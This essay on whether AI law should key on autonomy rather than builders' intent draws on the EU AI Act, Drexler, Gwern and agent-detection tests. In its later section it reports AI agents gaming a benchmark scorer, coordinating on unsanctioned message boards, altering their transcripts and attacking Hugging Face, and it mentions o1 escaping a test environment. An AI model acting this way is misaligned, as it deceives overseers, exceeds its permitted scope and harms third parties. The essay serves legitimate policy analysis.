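# Regulating how autonomously AI systems act instead of what their builders intended

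## What is the difference between regulating intent and regulating autonomy?

Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) apply to a system based on what its developer intended it to do, as shown, for example, by the use named in its instructions or the claims in its marketing. A rule of this kind is an *intent-keyed rule*. An *autonomy-keyed rule* applies based on how autonomously a system acts in practice, whatever its developer intended.

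The choice between regulating intent and regulating autonomy matters most for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps towards a goal with limited human involvement. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which the company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine and left it to choose the stock, set the prices and turn a profit. Anthropic meant to build an agent, so a rule about intent and a rule about autonomy would both have covered it. Only the rule about autonomy would cover *accidental agency*, where a system comes to act like an agent although its builders did not set out to make one.

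### The refund desk

In a hypothetical case, an online retailer's refund desk receives more emails than its staff can answer, so the retailer buys a classifier to sort them. A few months later it adds a language model that reads each complaint and drafts a plan for settling it, along with a store of past cases so that the drafts follow precedent. The finance team then connects its payment interface to save retyping. Finally, an engineer writes a short scheduling program that reruns the whole chain until the queue is empty, which makes the system an agent even though nobody set out to build one.

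Now suppose a payment fails because the customer's card has expired. The case stays in the queue. On the next run, the language model receives the record of the failed payment along with similar past cases, and drafts a different solution, perhaps store credit or a payment to another account on file. The runs continue until a solution works, and no employee reviews any of them.

The language model here is a *model*, meaning a trained neural network without the software around it. The whole desk is an *AI system*, meaning one or more models together with the tools, memory, instructions and interfaces that put them to use. It is also a *composed system* because the retailer assembled it from separate parts. Such systems often combine parts from different firms. The scheduler is the desk's *orchestration*, the software that determines which part runs next and passes results between parts.

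The same language model could only write text behind a chat window, and it needed the payment interface to spend money. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) make the general point in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that one underlying model can yield very different agents, depending on the tools and environment people give it. But *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks, found that legal definitions consistently fail to distinguish what a model can do from the architecture built around it.

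### Autonomy, agency, capability and generality

*Autonomy* is how far a system acts without a human directing or approving what it does. *Agency* is how far a system chooses and adapts its actions to reach a goal, and persists when it meets obstacles. A thermostat has autonomy but hardly any agency. It runs all winter unattended, but if someone leaves a window open, it just keeps heating. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that publishes widely used definitions of AI, draws the same contrast in a February 2026 working paper, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*.

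*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sharper test of agency. A system must generate actions directed at some objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and change its behaviour when that relation changes. Each condition is a matter of degree. The thermostat fails the test because it does not adapt, while a self-driving car does fairly well because it models how steering and braking alter its position and adjusts to the road. The OECD paper, by contrast, places a basic autonomous vehicle below the threshold for agency, along with the thermostat, because it cannot reason about goals. So there is no agreed point at which agency begins.

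An agent can also have more autonomy than another but less agency. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has only a calculator but runs continuously without supervision, compared with one that has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback.

*Capability* is how well a system can perform tasks, whether or not it does them alone. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Claude, by contrast, ran the vending machine business largely by itself but did so badly, repeatedly selling novelty metal cubes below cost.

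*Generality* is the range of tasks a system can perform. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate autonomy and generality on scales from 0 to 5. A Waymo driverless car rates 4 for autonomy but 2 for generality, because all it does is drive. ChatGPT-3.5, a 2022 chatbot, could translate, advise and write code, but it needed a person to start each task and check the result. It rates 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality.

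Usage in the field is looser than these definitions suggest. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares definitions from two companies. OpenAI describes agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, while Anthropic describes them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and choice of tools. The refund desk easily fits OpenAI's description but is a borderline case under Anthropic's, because the model picks the plan but the scheduler fixes the order in which the parts run. If a statute used the word "agent" without defining it, the courts would have to decide which systems it covered.

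Definitions of autonomy can also depend on intent. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, quoted in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), similarly includes the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The retailer could truthfully reply that it didn't design its system to operate autonomously. A rule based on autonomy therefore has to describe what the system does and omit the word "designed".

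### Four things called intent

"Intent" is also ambiguous. One meaning is the builder's wish to make an agent, which the retailer did not have because it only wanted a shorter queue.

Intent can also mean the purpose a provider declares to buyers and regulators. The EU AI Act calls this the *intended purpose*, the use a provider intends for a system, as shown by its instructions, marketing and technical documents. For the refund desk, it would be something like "handling refund requests".

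A builder's goal for a system can differ from what it declares to regulators. Tesla sold a feature named "Full Self-Driving" while telling California's motor-vehicle regulator that it was a "level two" driver-assistance feature, which needs a driver's constant supervision. *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2021), distinguishes the "aspirational" level of such a feature, which the developer hopes it will eventually achieve, from the "functional" level, which the developer assumes it can achieve now. Smith accepted that the feature was functionally driver assistance, but argued that the state's rules for testing automated vehicles still applied because the name announced Tesla's goal and customers were in effect testing an unfinished automated driver on public roads. Tesla's ambition was a large part of the case for applying the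 rules to its cars, so considering intent does not always help a developer avoid regulation.

Criminal lawyers use "intent" in another sense, for the guilty mind (*mens rea*) that most offences require. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that this requirement is awkward to apply to software. It may be no easier to apply to the people who build or use the software. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, observe that when harm comes from a chain of actions that no one specified, the developer may lack the required mental state, the user may be too far removed from the decision, and the system cannot bear legal duties. In their view, liability then attaches to none of the three.

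Finally, people ascribe goals to the system itself, as when a clerk says the refund desk "wants" the queue empty. Chiappetta and Mahari try to make this idea rigorous with the term "functional intentionality", which they define as a pattern of behaviour, explicitly excluding consciousness. They would score a system from 0 to 4 on each of five features (purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence) and average the scores. They present the test as a proposal, and nobody has validated it yet. Because the test bases intent on behaviour, a rule that used it would have more in common with a rule about autonomy than with one about a developer's plans.

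The argument against rules based on intent is mainly about relying on what the builder wanted and on the system's declared purpose. A guilty mind becomes relevant after someone has been harmed, and the goals ascribed to a system are one possible way to measure its agency.

### Where intent or autonomy can enter a rule

A legislator can decide which systems a law covers by what their builders intended or by how autonomously they act. Most of the EU AI Act's duties, for example, bind only systems "intended to be used" in certain listed areas or as safety components of certain products, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain. The United Kingdom's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses both criteria. Under section 1, which did not come into force when the Act passed, a vehicle satisfies the "self-driving test" if somebody designed or adapted it with the intention that a feature would let it travel autonomously,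 and if it can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if equipment rather than a person controls it and nobody is monitoring it with a view to stepping in at once, which are facts a bystander could check. Because the test requires both intent and capability, a car that turned out to be able to drive itself, though nobody intended it to, would fail. That worry is far-fetched for cars but less so for software that firms assemble from parts.

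The same choice arises over the duties that a law imposes on the systems it covers. A legislator could require tests suited to the provider's declared purpose, or could make duties heavier as autonomy rises. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest periodic review for a system that carries out one automated task under supervision, and continuous monitoring with a means of override for a highly autonomous one. Another possible duty is a *human checkpoint*, where the system must stop until a person approves the next action. A legislator might require checkpoints only for *consequential actions*, those that are costly, hard to reverse or harmful to others if they are wrong. A legislator could also set a *run limit*, a cap on the steps, time, computation, money or number of copies that a system may use before it must stop.

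In *AI Is Not A Product*, Anton Leicht sets out the usual way of assigning blame after a product causes harm. Developers advertise a purpose, and the harm is the user's fault if the user departed from that purpose and the developer's fault otherwise. Leicht thinks this stops working as agents act more independently, because fewer of their actions trace back to anyone's choice. For example, the refund desk could pay £40,000 to a fraudster even though the retailer used every component as advertised and every supplier's advertisement was true.

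A single statute could use both intent and autonomy as criteria. It could select systems by their declared purpose, impose stricter duties for more autonomous systems, and punish only people who acted with a guilty mind.

### The argument in steps

The argument for moving from intent to autonomy runs as follows:

1. Agency can arise in a system whose builders did not plan it.
2. Intent-keyed rules then fail to cover that system.
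3. Regulators can observe how autonomously a system acts.
4. Rules should therefore depend on autonomy instead of intent.

Researchers dispute every step, though some of the disputes are narrower than they look. In favour of step 1, Miehling and colleagues argue in a position paper that agency at the level of a whole system can emerge from the interaction of much simpler parts, and they describe mechanisms by which this could happen. Feng and colleagues instead treat autonomy as a deliberate design decision, and Chiappetta and Mahari trace behaviour that looks intentional to memory, planning depth and access to tools, all of which developers choose. But developers can also neglect to choose a level of autonomy, as happened with the retailer, whose five decisions about its refund desk did not include one about autonomy.

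Step 2 depends on which intent a rule uses. A rule for "systems designed as agents" would cover a rival's purpose-built refund agent but not the refund desk, though the two do the same work. A rule based on declared purpose would treat them alike, since both exist to handle refunds, and would leave out both if refunds were not on its list. Accidental agency is therefore mainly a problem for rules based on what the builder wanted. Rules based on declared purpose have a different problem, because a system's purpose reveals little about how much it does on its own. There is also disagreement about how much current law leaves out. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that the European framework already addresses the added risks of agents in principle, but that the practice needs work.

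On step 3, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report that the field has no standard way to classify or measure degrees of autonomy. Some checks still look easy. An inspector could use the payment logs to establish whether a person approved each refund before the money was sent. It is harder to determine whether that person read what they approved, or whether the finding will still hold after the retailer connects another tool.

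The argument also shifts from agency in step 1, which arises unplanned, to autonomy in step 3, which the inspector observes. The refund desk has both. If a clerk had to approve every payment, the desk would still show agency by devising new plans after each failure, but it would have much less autonomy, and a rule based on autonomy might not cover it. Whether that is a gap in the rule or a sensible exemption depends on how effective the clerk's review is.

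Even if the other three steps are sound, step 4 follows only if autonomy is also a good guide to harm. The unattended calculator is a reason to doubt this, because it is very autonomous but can do almost nothing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel tie the level of risk more closely to efficacy, their term for a system's power to change its surroundings. Instead of basing rules mainly on intent or autonomy, Leicht would regulate what goes into AI, above all the companies that develop it and the control of data, computing power and models.

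## Can an AI system become an agent without anyone planning it?

The refund desk is an invented example, so it cannot show that real systems become agents without anyone planning it. That claim is the first step in the argument for regulating autonomy, and the debate about it grew out of the broader question of whether powerful AI has to be an agent.

### Drexler's case for services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, argued that AI systems do not become agents without anyone planning it. He was writing against the common picture of advanced AI as a single mind-like agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals.

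Drexler's argument starts from the services people want AI to provide, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or caring for a patient. Each service breaks down into tasks, and none needs every skill. When someone needs a service that does not exist yet, other AI services can help to define the task, design and train a system for it, test the result and update it in use. Drexler counts this development work as a service too. A collection of services that includes it can keep extending its own range, so it is as general as any all-purpose agent, even if every system in it does a limited job. Some of those systems may be agents, but only because a task required one.

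Drexler thought that engineers already build AI systems from separate components. To build a self-driving car that talks to its passengers, they join components for vision, planning and speech rather than dividing up a universal mind. Separate components are also safer in some ways, because engineers can test each one alone, restrict the information it receives and use independent systems to check its proposals. Drexler added that components optimised for a bounded task would have no spare capacity to consider unrelated goals such as world domination.

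On this view, a unified agent is a design choice. But Drexler also warned that coupled services could develop "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors", and called for more research because there is no clear line between agents and other systems. Elsewhere in the report he expects developers to notice and avoid such combinations, which may be too optimistic for the refund desk, whose developer is an engineer trying to clear a backlog.

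Clark (2026), in the newsletter *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services instead of one inscrutable agent. Drexler's emphasis on separate components for different tasks has proved less accurate. A single language model now translates, summarises and writes code, and developers can turn it into a general-purpose agent by adding tools and a loop.

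### Why tools tend to become agents

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems which only give advice will lose out to systems which act. One reason is that waiting for human approval slows a system down, and this wait makes up more of the total delay as the software gets faster. If approval takes up half the time of each trade, even an infinitely fast trading algorithm can only double the pace.

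People can also become the weaker partner. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By Gwern's account, human errors, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games by around 2007.

Gwern's other main reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, where to spend its computation and when to query a database. It can also match any tool by not acting, so it should never do worse than the tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting does not help. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

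The word "want" in the essay's title is figurative. The pressure acts mostly on buyers and builders, who remove an approver or add a tool because they benefit. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about AI risk, similarly observes that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want that. This explains well why agents are spreading, but it mainly predicts agents that somebody built on purpose.

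*Tools want to become agents* argues that the pressure to become an agent could also come from within the system. It describes a tool whose task is to find the best plan its controller can carry out with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, perhaps the most powerful, so the best plan may be to let it act. The essay presents this as a fairly weak argument, and somebody would still have to carry out the plan.

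The other argument, from If Anyone Builds It, is that AI systems become more driven as companies train them to be more effective. The book's example is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of a test environment to fix a broken test. If the argument is right, agency can develop within a single model during training, before anyone connects it to other parts. But o1 already had a task to complete, so the episode is better evidence that a model can use unplanned means than that it can develop an unplanned goal.

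### Agency in pieces

Another reply to Drexler is that harmless components can add up to an agent because each can supply a different part of what an agent needs. An agent needs a goal, a memory of its situation, a way to make plans and a way to act on them. One person normally has all four, but in a company the owners set the goal, managers make the plans, the files serve as memory and staff do the work.

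The refund desk is similar. The queue supplies the goal, because a case counts as finished only when it leaves the queue. The store of past cases is the memory, the language model makes the plans and the payment interface acts on them. None of these is an agent by itself. The language model stops once it has written a draft, and the payment interface pays whatever amount it receives. The scheduler, probably the simplest program involved, joins them into a loop.

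An inspector who examined each supplier's product separately might find nothing wrong, which is one reason to test whole systems. But separable parts are also easy to remove. Without the scheduler, for example, the desk would handle each case once and stop.

### A test that leaves out the builder

Whether the assembled desk is an agent depends on the definition, and a rule based on autonomy should use one that doesn't refer to what the retailer intended. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers such a definition. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing an action in each situation) if its actions affected the world differently.

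Suppose a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. It would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

In their worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it heads left, its chance is 0.3. If the experimenter then changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the two chances swap, and the mouse starts heading left once it has had enough trials to learn this.

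To make this precise, Kenton and colleagues separate each variable from its mechanism. The variable might be the direction the mouse takes on one trial, and its mechanism is the rule that produces the direction. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed and records which mechanisms respond. Two further checks identify decisions and goals:

- **Decisions.** The experimenter cuts the mouse's choice off from its effects, so that its direction has no influence on where it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to keep track of the cheese. If its rule stops responding, the earlier responses were for the sake of those effects, and the choice of direction is a decision.
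- **Goals.** The experimenter cuts an outcome off from its later consequences. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so position was only a means. Getting the cheese leads to nothing further in the model, and the mouse adapts to it anyway, so it is the goal.

The authors prove that this procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change.

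### Testing the refund desk

Before the engineer wrote the scheduler, the desk failed the test. The language model read a complaint and drafted a plan, usually a card refund, and the payment interface tried it once. If the card network had started rejecting refunds while store credit still worked, the language model would have kept drafting card refunds, because nobody had arranged for the rejections to reach it. Kenton and colleagues point out that an existing thermostat, similarly, would not adapt if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room.

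If we add the scheduler and it also files the result of every attempt among the past cases, the model drafts a different solution after a failure. This is not yet enough to pass the test, because a system working down a fixed list written by a programmer (card, then store credit, then another account) would also switch after a failure, without any change in its policy.

The inspector therefore has to compare the desk's behaviour over many cases. After a few hundred rejections, the store of past cases holds many failed card refunds and successful credits, and a model that follows precedent should begin to propose store credit first. If the inspector then repairs the card network and blocks store credit, the first proposals should gradually shift back. A desk using the fixed list would start with the card throughout. A desk that shifts in both directions has adapted its policy to the effects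 of its actions, even though its language model has not changed.

The other two checks show what the desk is adapting for. First, the inspector closes cases at random, regardless of what the desk proposes, for long enough that the records reflect it. If the desk's proposals then stop tracking which payment method works, it had been choosing methods in order to close cases. Next, the inspector changes what it takes to close a case, so that closing one no longer depends on satisfying the customer. If the desk still adapts to the new requirement, its goal is to close cases. The experiment could show this even if the retailer sincerely declares that the desk exists to satisfy customers.

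Whether a system counts as an agent depends on where the inspector draws its boundary. A thermostat together with its designers is an agent by this definition, because designers who knew about the altered heater would have built a different thermostat. Similarly, the desk without its scheduler would count as an agent if the system included the staff, who would eventually notice the rejected refunds. A rule based on the test would have to exclude the people, or it would cover almost every device. It would also have to specify which variables to examine, because that choice affects which variables count as decisions or goals and may affect whether the test identifies any agent, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge.

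The same authors say that a policy learned by trial and error is generally not an agent once training ends, because it no longer changes. The desk's language model doesn't change either, but the records it receives do, so the system as a whole still adapts.

The test is also easy to pass. A program that learns which of two payment methods works better would count as an agent. Passing the test could therefore hardly justify heavy legal duties without some evidence of what the system can do and how much it does unsupervised.

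### Agency from composition

People often treat three different things as accidental agency: agency that arises when someone connects parts, autonomy that grows as operators change settings, and unplanned behaviour in groups of agents. The evidence for them differs a lot.

The refund desk belongs with the first, which has mostly theoretical support. Drexler raised the possibility as a subject for further study, and Miehling and colleagues describe their mechanisms in a position paper. Kenton and colleagues provide a more exact example in the actor-critic design, which is common in machine learning. One component, the actor, chooses actions by following the advice of another, the critic, whose only objective is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. An analyst who did not count the actor as a separate agent could conclude that the system was not trying to influence its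 surroundings. Kenton and colleagues consider that conclusion wrong, because the two components together do steer events towards reward.

Agency can therefore be spread across a system's parts, so analysing the parts separately may miss it. But engineers build actor-critic systems to obtain reward, so this example does not show that agency can arise by accident. The refund desk example adds a reason to think it could, because its parts are so ordinary. How often firms combine such parts without realising they have made an agent is an empirical question.

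### Autonomy that creeps up

Suppose instead that the retailer starts with a clerk who approves every refund. After a quiet month, the manager lets the AI system pay refunds of up to £20 without approval. The manager later raises the limit to £200, then turns approval off during the Christmas backlog. Someone also connects the AI system to the loyalty-points system. Each change is deliberate, but nobody decides how autonomous the AI system should be overall.

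The test in *Discovering Agents* would give the same result at every stage, so a regulator would need a separate measure of autonomy to detect the change.

Gwern's argument fits this case best. Besides chess, the essay cites the American military drone programme, which struggled to recruit and keep enough pilots, and where there were signs that operational pressure was leading human controllers to approve actions without really reviewing them. Gwern chose these examples to support an argument, and neither involves today's AI agents. Still, the mechanism is easy to believe, because approval takes time every day but helps only on the rare day when it stops a mistake. It also doesn't depend on any surprising property of software, so creeping autonomy is the most plausible of the three for an ordinary business.

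Rules that rely on a developer's intentions at launch are weaker when a system can become an agent afterward. The developer may honestly have intended an assistant that asks permission, while the customer has spent a year running one that acts without it.

### Unplanned behaviour in groups of agents

Even systems built as agents can behave as a group in ways that nobody planned. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, define emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that arises from the interaction of its components and that the components alone cannot explain. They develop scenarios in which trading agents in an electricity market follow one another or collude without an explicit agreement, and in which agents on a power grid develop their own way of communicating. They constructed these scenarios to identify risks, so the scenarios do not show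 how often such behaviour occurs.

Something like this happened at OpenAI in July 2026, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside account. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, where they studied about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages.

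OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an AI can exploit a specified software flaw. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents assigned to them began looking for ways to cheat and found traces of one another. On July 8 one agent set up what became the main message board, and by July 13 roughly 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

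The agents then divided up the work. One became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents developed conventions such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid disrupting shared projects, though these did not always work. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others.

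The agents all wanted to get the benchmark's automatic scorer to pass them on the impossible tasks. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. In their recorded reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and unethical. According to METR, they took part because they expected the research to be broadly useful and were generally inclined to help their peers.

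OpenAI had built these systems as agents, told them to break into software and given them tools to do it. It had not planned for them to communicate, divide the labour or attack another company. The incident is strong evidence of unplanned group behaviour, but it does not show that agency can arise from parts that are not agents, because every participant was already an agent.

It is harder to say how much the group added. Individual agents had begun trying to cheat before they found each other, so the group did not create that tendency. But METR judges that the agents reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. METR is unsure how difficult those milestones were, and its investigators had to rely heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the transcripts. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message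 boards in training since May, so this one was not entirely new.

A rule for "systems designed as agents" would have covered all 1,200 agents, and so would a rule based on their autonomy. But under either rule, an inspector who assessed one agent in isolation could have missed what the agents would do together. The procedure of Kenton and colleagues has the opposite weakness, because it counts several agents with the same goal as one. They regard this as an error to correct, but a regulator might find it useful to count a few hundred agents working on one attack as a single agent.

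### Do any systems set their own goals?

Sceptics can fairly reply that the best-known agents exist because a company decided to make them. Anthropic put Claude in charge of a vending machine, and AI companies openly sell agents. Darius and colleagues go further, stating that as of December 2025 no software agents were setting their own goals without an overall goal from their developers. They give no source for this statement, which appears in a background section, and they did not survey the agents in use.

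The July 2026 incident is some evidence against the statement but does not clearly refute it. The agents took up many goals that nobody had given them, such as altering their own transcripts and breaking into Hugging Face. Most of these served the overall goal that OpenAI had set, which was a passing score. The stronger evidence against the statement is that some agents risked their own tasks to help others pass, which was no part of their assignment. Even so, these agents were pursuing a collective version of the goal they had started with.

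In any case, a system can be an accidental agent without choosing its overall goal. The refund desk got its goal from the retailer.

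## Where does present law depend on what the builder intended?

The retailer could describe its refund desk as a system that settles refund requests. European law starts from descriptions like this. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, places most of its duties on a system's *provider*, roughly whoever develops it and sells it or puts it into use under their own name. It places lighter duties on the *deployer*, who uses the system at work. The retailer is probably both, because it assembled the desk for its own staff.

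### The definition of an AI system

Article 3(1) of the Act covers a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. The word "designed" is unlikely to exempt the retailer, because the definition sets no minimum level of autonomy. The language model probably met the definition when it drafted its first plan, long before anyone wrote the scheduler. The definition also covers "explicit or implicit objectives", so the system can qualify even though nobody wrote down "empty the queue" as a goal.

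The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that agents are not a separate legal category and that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are enough to cover them. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

The Act therefore covers an accidental agent from the start, but this alone brings few duties. The Act bans some harmful forms of manipulation by any AI system. Since 2 August 2026, transparency rules have also applied to systems intended to interact with people or generate content. If the desk writes to customers to offer store credit, the retailer may have to make clear that they are dealing with an AI system. These rules do not stop the desk from making payments that no employee has approved.

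### Where the refund desk drops out

The EU AI Act's heavier duties, such as risk management and human oversight, apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways under Article 6, and both depend on its intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider specifies in its documents and statements.

The first route covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The system must be such a product or be intended as a safety component of one, and the product must need a safety assessment by an outside body. The desk is neither a regulated product nor a safety component. However, this route does not depend only on the declared purpose. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, gives the example of software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance.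 Its purpose is to save energy, but it may count as a safety component because a failure could produce carbon monoxide.

The second route is a list in Annex III of the Act. It covers certain uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential public and private services
- law enforcement
- migration
- justice and democratic processes

The category closest to the refund desk is essential services, which includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits, scoring people's credit and pricing life or health insurance. Refunding a pair of shoes is none of these, so the retailer has no duty under the Act to run a risk-management system for the desk.

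That result did not depend on whether a clerk approves the payments. According to Freshfields, the draft guidelines state that human involvement cannot by itself keep a system out of the high-risk class, because a human reviewer does not change what the system is for. By the same reasoning, the retailer could go from approving every refund to approving none without changing the desk's legal class.

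Suppose the retailer's personnel department had connected similar parts to screen job applications. Recruitment is on the list, so that system would be high-risk whether or not anyone had planned for it to become an agent. A classifier that sorts documents into fixed categories might qualify on its own for an exemption in Article 6(3), which covers narrow procedural tasks among other things, but the draft guidelines treat the combined configuration as one system. Enzai, a company that sells AI compliance software, quotes a passage that extends this to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve "an intended high-risk purpose".

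That phrase leaves a gap for systems that start doing things nobody intended. If clerks still approved some refunds, for example, the desk might begin sending difficult cases to whichever clerk approves them fastest, because this empties the queue sooner. Annex III covers systems that allocate tasks to workers or monitor their performance, and the desk might then be doing both, although nobody intended it to manage staff and no document describes it as doing so. Freshfields concludes that a mismatch between what a system does and how its provider describes it will not protect the provider. But the draft's passage on intended purpose is narrower, since it deals with providers whose own materials allow or promote high-risk uses. The retailer would therefore have a respectable argument that its desk is still not high-risk.

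The question will not come up in practice for a while, because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The rules for Annex III systems moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one of the standards, on quality management, by October 2026.

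### When someone changes what a system is for

The Act accounts for changes in how a system is used after its first provider releases it. Under Article 25(1), a distributor, deployer or other third party becomes a provider if they put their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or change the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

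Under Article 25(2), the original provider is no longer legally the provider of the altered system once one of these events occurs. It must still cooperate with the new provider and supply the necessary information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system. If the retailer used a supplier's general writing assistant to rank job applicants, the retailer would take on the provider's duties and the supplier would normally have to help.

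Article 25 applies to people who repurpose a system, even if they never thought of themselves as developers, but its triggers do not include an increase in autonomy. The engineer's scheduler let the desk retry failed cases by itself, but the desk's purpose was still to handle refunds. The clause on substantial modification would not cover this change either, because it applies only to systems that are already high-risk. Nor does Article 25 cover the desk that starts managing clerks, because it requires a person to modify the intended purpose, and no person did.

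### Faroldi's case against intended purpose

The problems so far involve systems whose purpose is clear but missing from a list. Faroldi (2026), who directs a research centre on reasoning and AI at the University of Pavia, raises a deeper objection in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*. Faroldi argues that the Act borrows its idea of risk from product safety, and that this idea breaks down for sufficiently general agents because it requires a defined purpose, a limited set of foreseeable misuses, and harms of calculable probability and severity.

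A general agent is valuable because it does whatever its user needs. Its provider could declare its purpose to be "helping users", but that is too vague to show which risks to examine, and any purpose narrow enough to show them would misdescribe the product. Faroldi sees an implicit admission of this problem in the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which do not require an intended purpose.

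The argument about misuse is that a developer can't list every way to misuse a coding agent, as a manufacturer can for a coffee machine. A coffee machine can be misused in only a few ways, but a coding agent can combine actions in sequences that no developer anticipated, including some that it discovers for itself.

The harm an agent might cause is difficult to calculate because the agent itself affects how likely that harm is. A boiler does not respond to an engineer's estimate of how often it will leak, but an agent learns and acts strategically. It also changes its surroundings, perhaps by sending an email or starting a transaction, and how bad the result is depends partly on what it does next. Faroldi regards all three failures as conceptual, meaning that better data or more careful testing would not fix them.

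The objection about misuse seems overstated to me for many systems, because a provider can foresee a kind of harm without listing every way it could happen.

A retailer cannot predict every plan its language model will draft, but it can foresee that software with access to a payment interface might pay the wrong person, so it can cap payments. This foresight is less useful for an agent with a browser, a code editor and a company's passwords, because that agent can cause more kinds of harm in more ways.

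Faroldi also offers a way to calculate risk for agents in closed settings. An assessor lists constraints that the agent must not violate, estimates the probability of each violation, weights it by its seriousness and adds up the results. Suppose the desk pays the wrong account in 1 case in 1,000, at an average cost of £200, and refunds a customer twice in 1 case in 100, at an average cost of £40. The expected loss is 0.001 × £200 + 0.01 × £40, or 60p a case. The assessor does not need to know what the retailer intended. But the estimate holds only while the setting stays the same, so the assessor would have to redo it once someone connected the loyalty-points system.

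For general agents, Faroldi thinks such calculations are impossible and proposes building agents that treat legal norms as reasons for action, much as the law expects people to do. Faroldi admits that the technical advances this would require are demanding.

### Intent on paper

The best reply to Faroldi is that the Act defines intent by what the provider's documents say. Under Article 3(12), an inspector checks the manual and the sales brochure and does not need to find out what the provider secretly hoped for. A provider that advertises a product for everything has therefore declared a very broad purpose.

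The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider's materials present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude those uses. This applies especially where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the examples or marketing promote them. Limits on use must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials.

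A vague purpose therefore makes a general agent sold as a helper for any office task high-risk, rather than preventing its classification. The test also takes account of capability, through what is feasible and foreseeable, so the draft now depends somewhat less on intent and more on what the system can do.

This answers only part of Faroldi's objection, because the provider must assess a system's risks as well as classify it. If an agent counts as high-risk for recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking, its provider must still work out what could go wrong in each, and the breadth of the product makes that as hard as Faroldi says. The provider's easiest solution is to sell a narrower product with real limits on its use. Regulators may welcome that, though it would amount to conceding that the Act's method suits bounded agents best.

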